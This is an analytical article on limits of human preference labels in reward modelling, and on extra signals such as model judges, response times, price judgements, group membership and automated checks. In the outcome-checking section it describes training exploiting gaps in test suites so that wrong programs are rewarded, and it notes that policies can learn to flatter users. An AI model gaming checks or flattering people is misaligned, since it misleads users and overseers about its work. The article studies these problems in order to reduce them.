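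Developers can also pause training, collect new comparisons of the current policy's answers, and update the reward model before continuing. Gao and colleagues estimate from their formula that splitting a run into k such rounds raises the final gold score by k₂ · d · log k, assuming the constants stay the same in every round. The extra labelling corrects the reward model's errors on unfamiliar text, but not a bias that the judges share, because that bias affects the new labels too.

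## What other information lowers each part of the error

A second signal can lower the error floor only if it contains something about the latent target that the labels don't. The chain rule for mutual information makes this exact. Write Y* for the target, H for the human labels and E for the extra signal:

I(Y*; H, E) = I(Y*; H) + I(Y*; E | H).

The last term is the information E adds about the target beyond what the labels provide. It can be zero even if E is accurate.

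Suppose one answer in each pair is better, and either is equally likely to be the better one. Unlimited labels reveal which answer the majority prefers, and the majority is right on 80% of pairs. Its choice then provides 0.28 bits of information per pair about which answer is better. A model trained to copy the majority is also right on 80% of pairs, but it adds no information because it is wrong on the same ones. A fact-checker who is right on 80% of pairs, and whose errors are independent of the majority's, adds 0.18 bits per pair.

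More information doesn't always reduce the error. The majority and the fact-checker agree on 68% of pairs, and they are right on 94% of those. On the other 32%, the learner can do no better than chance, so the overall error is still 20%. Rodriguez Dominguez states that an informative extra signal strictly lowers the floor under mild conditions, but in this example only the theoretical lower bound falls, from 20% to about 12%. A third independent source of the same quality would lower the actual error to about 10%. The second source is still useful because its disagreements with the first show which third of the pairs an expert should check.

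### Why a model judge may add little

Developers often add a model judge's verdicts to human labels. Rodriguez Dominguez argues that such verdicts can correct some random errors but add no fundamentally new information about the target. This is true when the judge's only information about the target comes from the same labels. If people prefer the longer of two answers about boiling eggs, a judge trained on their choices will also pick the longer one, so its verdicts will only repeat the bias.

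But language models also learn from textbooks, manuals and code, so a model judge might detect a wrong painkiller dose that every labeller missed. The judge would then add information that the labels lack, making the last term of the chain rule positive.

Model judges also make errors. *Rating the Raters* (2026) placed nine language models on a scale calibrated with human ratings of hateful comments. All nine flagged content more readily than the median person, so averaging their verdicts would not remove this bias. Their scores can also be unstable. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) had models rate the same answer ten times, and at least one in five ratings differed from the most common one. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), the judges' scores for single answers often contradicted their own pairwise choices, although human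 evaluators were inconsistent too.

### The experiments behind the three-part theory

Rodriguez Dominguez tested the theory in four settings, each time mixing a score learned from human preferences, or a stand-in for one, with an extra signal. The theory predicts that the error of the human-only score will stop falling at some level and that the error of the mixture will fall below that level.

The first setting uses real preference pairs from HH-RLHF. Three small language models learned reward scores from the labels, and the extra signal was the likelihood that another small model, TinyLlama, gave to each answer. Rodriguez Dominguez calls TinyLlama a verifier, but likelihood measures how predictable a text is, not whether it is correct. The table gives accuracy on held-out pairs for the human-only score and for an equal mixture:

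| Training pairs | BERT-tiny | DistilRoBERTa | RoBERTa-base |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 39.9% / 45.8% | 43.3% / 43.6% | 44.1% / 46.5% |
| 2,000 | 37.3% / 41.1% | 35.5% / 39.5% | 34.9% / 38.4% |
| 4,000 | 41.0% / 40.9% | 40.6% / 40.9% | 39.7% / 40.9% |
| 8,000 | 42.9% / 42.7% | 44.6% / 43.0% | 44.4% / 42.8% |
| 16,000 | 43.7% / 46.1% | 44.1% / 44.7% | 45.7% / 46.5% |

Every figure is below the 50% expected from random guessing. With 300 test pairs, BERT-tiny's human-only accuracy of 39.9% is about 3.5 standard errors below 50%, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Reversing all of its human-only choices would give 60.1% accuracy, compared with 54.2% for reversing the mixture's. The mixture's apparent gain therefore comes from weakening a score that tends to rank pairs in the wrong order.

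A simple sign error doesn't explain the results either. If the scores were merely reversed, flipping 40% of the training labels should have raised accuracy towards 50%. When Rodriguez Dominguez did this, BERT-tiny's human-only accuracy fell slightly, to 38.9%, so the labels seem to have had little influence on its ranking. The mixture stayed at about 46%. Rodriguez Dominguez takes this as robustness to annotation noise, but a score that hardly depends on the labels would also change little when they get worse. Quadrupling the weight on TinyLlama's likelihood also changed accuracy by less than a point, perhaps because one of the two signals already dominated the mixture.

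Human-only accuracy rose by 6 to 11 points from 2,000 to 16,000 pairs, with no sign of a plateau, and the mixture's lead shrank from about 4 points to between 0.6 and 2.4. At 8,000 pairs, human-only training scored higher than the mixture for all three models. All three did worse with 2,000 pairs than with 1,000, which suggests that the two experiments differed in some other way.

Even a working version of this test couldn't detect a floor on error relative to the latent target, because it scores predictions against human choices. A mixture that corrected a shared bias would agree with those choices less often.

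The second setting is synthetic, with a known true reward. The third uses GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where each pair contains one correct and one incorrect solution. Here w is the weight on the human score, and the extra signal gets the rest:

| Weight w on the human score | Accuracy, synthetic task | Alignment error, synthetic task | Accuracy, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51.0% | 0.33 | 100% |
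| 0.25 | 51.3% | 0.53 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 51.0% | 1.17 | 98.3% |
| 0.75 | 50.2% | 2.80 | 86.8% |
| 1 | 49.3% | 5.20 | 69.6% |

In the synthetic task, the alignment error grows sixteenfold while accuracy stays near 50% at every weight. The extra signal alone ranks pairs no better than chance, so it can't have restored the missing information about which answer is better. Rodriguez Dominguez takes the growing error as confirmation of the theory, but an error measure can grow because the scores get larger, even if their order hardly changes.

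The GSM8K result follows from the set-up. The extra signal is 1 for a solution with the right final answer and 0 otherwise, so using it alone is the same as marking with the answer key. In the mixture, the correct solution scores higher unless the wrong one's human score is higher by more than (1 − w)/w, which is 3 at w = 0.25, 1 at w = 0.5 and 1/3 at w = 0.75. The column therefore shows only how far the human score was wrong. The human score was higher for the wrong solution in 30.4% of pairs, by more than 1/3 in 13.2%, by more than 1 in 1.7%, and never by more than 3. A more informative test would be to train on checked answers to some problems and then score solutions to new problems without their key.

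The fourth setting, HumanEval, pairs a working program with a faulty one. The extra signal is whether the program passes its tests, and the "human" score comes from a learned model of style. The tests alone were right on 100% of pairs, while the style score alone and an equal mixture of the two were each right on 48.1%.

Rodriguez Dominguez attributes the null result to the normalisation, which subtracts each signal's batch average and divides by its standard deviation. This explanation works if working and faulty programs were in separate batches, because every program's correctness signal would then equal its batch average and become 0, leaving only style to distinguish the programs. In a mixed batch, the working program would get +1 and the faulty one −1. If style scores are normally distributed and unrelated to correctness, the mixture would then be right on about 92% of pairs. The null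 result is probably due to a mistake in combining the signals, and it shows that a learner can fail to use the right answer even when its data contains it.

None of the four settings measures annotation noise, preference bias and semantic distortion separately. Doing so would require a task with a known target. Researchers would introduce random labeling mistakes, a bias shared across annotators, and merged categories, one at a time and in combination, then increase the number of labels until the error stops falling.

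### Matching the signal to the source

More labels already remove most annotation noise, so other signals mainly save labelling effort there. For preference bias and semantic distortion, the choice of signal matters more:

| Extra signal | What it can supply | Error it can bring |
|---|---|---|
| Response times | Strength of preference | Slow readers and careful people look indifferent |
| Graded labels or prices | Strength of preference | People use the scale differently |
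| Group membership | Whose preferences differ | Small groups provide few labels, and members differ |
| Help for the judge | Facts the judge would miss | The helper's mistakes and leans |
| Checked outcomes | Results that don't depend on anyone's opinion | Gaps in the check, which training exploits |

### Response times

People usually decide faster when they have a strong preference. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, use response times to recover average utility from anonymous people who each make one choice.

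In the drift-diffusion model from psychology, a person comparing A and B accumulates evidence until they reach a decision. The balance of evidence drifts towards the better answer at a speed v, equal to their utility difference, but also varies at random. The person chooses A if the balance reaches +θ first, or B if it reaches −θ first. The probability of choosing A is σ(2θv), which is the Bradley–Terry formula with a choice sharpness of c = 2θ, and the average decision time is (θ/v) · tanh(θv).

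In the earlier example, 60% of users prefer A by 0.1 and 40% prefer B by 0.8. At c = 20, A gets 53% of the labels, although B has the higher average utility. With θ = 10, A's supporters take 76 units of time on average to choose, and B's supporters take 12.5. The slower responses show that most of A's support comes from weak preferences.

Echenique and colleagues use response times to make an exact correction. They count a choice of A as +1 and a choice of B as −1, then multiply this by a weight that depends on the response time. They prove that exactly one smooth weighting makes the average of this product equal v for every possible v. Averaging over everyone therefore gives the average utility difference, here 0.6 × 0.1 − 0.4 × 0.8 = −0.26, which favors B. With enough data, the welfare ratio approaches 1, which choices alone can't guarantee.

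The weighting depends on θ, which a developer wouldn't know. Very fast decisions reveal it, because their frequency depends mainly on how far away the threshold is. For response times T,

−log E[e^(−sT)] / √(2s)

approaches θ as s grows. The estimate converges slowly, so Echenique and colleagues add a correction that cancels its largest error.

On simulated data, the error of a Bradley–Terry fit levelled off, while the error of the method that used additional information kept falling. A second test used 13,793 real choices by 98 people between a smaller sum of money today and a larger one later. With 5,000 choices, the method's estimate of the average preference was within about 4 degrees of the target direction, compared with 6 to 7 degrees using choices alone. Both estimates were close to the target, so the gain on real data was small. Choosing between sums of money also takes far less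 reading than comparing two essays.

The method assumes that everyone has the same threshold, so it underestimates the strength of preferences in people who are more cautious than assumed. Someone with θ = 20 and a preference of 0.8 takes 25 units of time on average, which would suggest a preference of about 0.4 if θ were assumed to be 10. Echenique and colleagues discuss adjustments for different thresholds and for time spent reading. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) uses a loss designed so that small errors in the timing model don't bias the learned reward. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) uses the same psychological model to show that response times can help a reward model adapt to new kinds of user when choices alone cannot, although it assumes several annotators with identical preferences.

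Response time performed poorly when Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) tested it on real language-model data in *ResponseRank*. They trained reward models on MultiPref, where 227 crowdworkers compared answers and four people judged each pair. Response time did poorly even though their method, which ranks comparisons by apparent strength, uses it only to compare judgements by the same person, so a slow reader doesn't look indifferent. Kaufmann and colleagues suspect that the recorded times included time people spent on other questions in the form, such as explaining their choices.

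Using agreement among the four annotators worked better, raising the RewardBench 2 benchmark score by 3.0 points. It also matched ordinary training with about 30% fewer pairs. By the chain rule, agreement only restores the information that a majority vote discards, so it adds nothing for someone who already has all four labels.

Xing measured how much information response times carry in the experiment with tilted bars. One choice carried 0.33 bits about which bar was better and by how much, but only 0.0001 bits about the size of the difference alone. Response time carried 0.035 bits about the size, so collecting one bit would take about 30 judgements. People averaged 2.2 seconds on ties and 1.4 seconds on the largest differences.

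Xing recommends using response times to tell close answers from ones with a hidden difference, which seems optimistic. If labellers notice only a tenth of a difference, the evidence probably drifts a tenth as fast, so they will take as long as they would if the difference really were that small. Response times can reveal how strongly people feel about what they have noticed, but can't distinguish a flaw nobody sees from a tie.

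Eye movements could help detect a bias towards whichever option catches the eye. In the same data, each extra second spent looking at one bar went with a rise of 0.91 in the log-odds of choosing it, about as much as one step of real difference. But eye movements have a similar limit, as leaning towards an option may also make people look at it longer.

### Grades and prices

The most direct way to learn how strong a preference is would be to ask the annotator. Afsharrad and colleagues compared their method for seven-grade labels with an ordinary Bradley–Terry model on the same pairs. Their method made 282 errors on RewardBench, while the Bradley–Terry model made 433. When it scored the wrong answer higher, the average margin was 0.50, compared with 3.83 for Bradley–Terry. Part of this difference in margin could come from their method giving smaller scores overall, since their training keeps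 the boundaries between grades close to zero. Results were mixed against other methods that use the same grades. Their best version had the highest average in seven of twelve combinations of dataset, model and benchmark.

Kaufmann and colleagues found a smaller benefit. Labels of "slight" or "clear" preference added 0.6 points on RewardBench 2, which was not statistically significant.

Grades still don't show how many slight improvements are worth one large one. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) asked people how much they would pay to replace one answer with the other. In their example, one model fixes a dangerous medical error, worth 100, while another makes two stylistic improvements worth 0.2 each. The second model wins two comparisons out of three, but the first is far more valuable. They prove that no method that uses only comparisons can always pick the preferred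 model. They also tracked the loss on 100 validation pairs during a DPO run and found that it was higher at the end than at the start for 27% of them, so training does improve some prompts at the expense of others.

Their dataset has more than 25,000 such judgements from five labellers, who reported needing only about 6–10% more time per pair. Models trained on the prices predicted held-out prices with 56% less squared error than models trained on the choices. But training on choices doesn't teach a model to produce scores in units of money, so some of that gap may come from the difference in units.

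The prices were also hypothetical, and people with more money can offer more. Whitfill and Slocum correct for differences in wealth by dividing each person's prices by the standard deviation of that person's prices, but this can also remove real differences in how strongly people feel. If B's supporters in the earlier example feel eight times as strongly as A's about every pair they judge, the correction gives each supporter equal weight, and A wins again by 60 to 40. Prices therefore help more with trade-offs between one person's prompts than with trade-offs between people.

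The way a developer asks for feedback can also change what people prefer. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) found that human ratings and rankings of the same answers sometimes conflicted. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) reports that side-by-side comparison amplifies small differences in tone and style, while separate scores are hard to compare across raters. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026) found that people and model judges often agreed on the order of answers even when their absolute scores differed. Rescaling the model judge's scores can help in that case, but not when the human raters disagree with each other.

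Grades and prices don't remove a bias that labelers share. Labelers who overvalue long answers will call the longer one "significantly better" and offer more money for it.

### Knowing which group a user belongs to

If the system could distinguish the two groups of users in the earlier example, it could give each group its preferred answer. Average utility would be 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.72, compared with 0.66 for always giving B.

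Brodkey and colleagues learn such a policy for groups that may overlap, such as parents and people who work from home. Their method keeps a separate policy for each group, and a user gets a weighted mixture of the policies for the groups they belong to. They prove that, with enough comparisons, every group gets the best worst-case guarantee that choices allow, measured against the best single policy for that group.

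The coffee study described earlier used ratings from 3,369 people and six groups, one of which was everyone. Using group membership lowered the worst-served group's welfare ratio to 1.08, from 1.28 under Nash learning, but an untrained policy that picked one of the four coffees at random scored 1.12. Most of the improvement over Nash learning therefore came from avoiding the harm it did to some groups. Brodkey and colleagues chose the groups by judgement, partly after looking at some of the data.

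In a second study, a language model playing different personas rated six explanations of why the sky is blue. The worst-group ratio was 1.07 with group membership, 1.36 for Nash learning and 1.74 for random choice. Random choice did badly partly because two of the six explanations were wrong. These results show that the method can work on text, but not how real people differ.

Group membership helps only if it predicts preferences. Brodkey and colleagues prove that if it doesn't, the worst-case guarantee can't improve. The error in learning a group's preferences depends on how many comparisons come from its members, so learning the preferences of a group that makes up 1% of users takes about 100 times as many comparisons in total as learning those of the whole population to the same accuracy. A policy that uses group membership will still flatter users if every group likes flattery.

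### Helping the judge see more

A tool that points out errors, runs code or finds a source can help a labeller notice what matters. In Xing's model, the log-odds of choosing the better answer are d + aΔ, where Δ is that answer's true advantage, a is the attention labellers pay to it, and d is the pull of other features. Suppose Δ is 2, but labellers notice only a tenth of it (a = 0.1), and the worse answer's attractive format pulls them towards it by 0.5 (d = −0.5). Labellers then choose the better answer 43% of the time, which rises to 62% if a tool raises a to 0.5.

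The same change also cuts the number of labels needed by a factor of about 25, because that number falls roughly with the square of a.

A helper can also introduce its own bias. If its explanation makes the worse answer more persuasive by 0.7, the share of people choosing the better answer falls back to 45%, despite the extra attention. Goel and colleagues found that language models' mistakes tend to become more alike as the models improve, so a helper may miss the same errors as the policy it is meant to check. One safeguard is to test the helper on pairs with known errors and count how often people choose correctly with and without it.

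### Checking the outcome

For some tasks, a developer can check whether an answer is correct instead of asking labellers which answer looks better. The developer can run a program against tests, put a proof through a proof checker, or compare a mathematical answer with the key. A good check isn't affected by length, tone or flattery, and it can detect faults that no labeller would see.

A test suite makes errors when it leaves out cases that a program gets wrong. Suppose that out of 100 programs from the starting policy, 20 are correct, 2 are wrong but pass every test, and 78 fail. If training keeps only the programs that pass, 2 out of 22, or 9%, will be wrong, compared with 80% at the start. On a harder problem, where only one program in 100 is correct and two wrong ones still pass, 67% of the passing programs are wrong. More training on the same tests doesn't help, because correct programs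 and wrong programs that pass get the same reward. This happened in Wen and colleagues' study when training rewarded programs for passing only two simple tests.

Even complete tests cover only part of what a user wants. They can show that a program gives the right output, but usually not that another person could maintain it. A developer who wants both still needs some judgement of how clear the code is, and that judgement brings biases with it.

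### What laboratories use

Leading developers now combine these sources. OpenAI's May 2025 post on the GPT-4o update lists several things its reward signals are based on, including whether answers are correct, helpful, safe, consistent with the company's published rules for model behaviour, and liked by users.

Reports on open models give more detail about which kinds of feedback are used for which tasks. Alibaba's 2025 report on Qwen3 describes fixed rules for tasks with clear requirements, a model judge that compares answers with a reference when one exists, and a reward model trained on human preference data when there is no reference. DeepSeek's 2025 report on R1 describes automatic checks for mathematics, code and logic, and reward models for general requests. A later version of that report says that an earlier DeepSeek model, rather than people, chose the winners in the comparisons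 used to train the helpfulness reward model.

According to Moonshot AI's 2025 report on Kimi K2, the model compares pairs of its own answers against written criteria when a task has no checkable answer, and training on checkable tasks keeps improving it as a judge. This method reduces the need for human labels, but it assumes that the criteria cover what users value and that skill at judging mathematics or code carries over to advice and essays.

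Some 2025 training recipes therefore still used human comparisons directly, mainly where no one could check the outcome. In others, models did much of the comparing that people used to do. None of these documents gives the share of the training signal that came from people, and developers may have changed their methods since.
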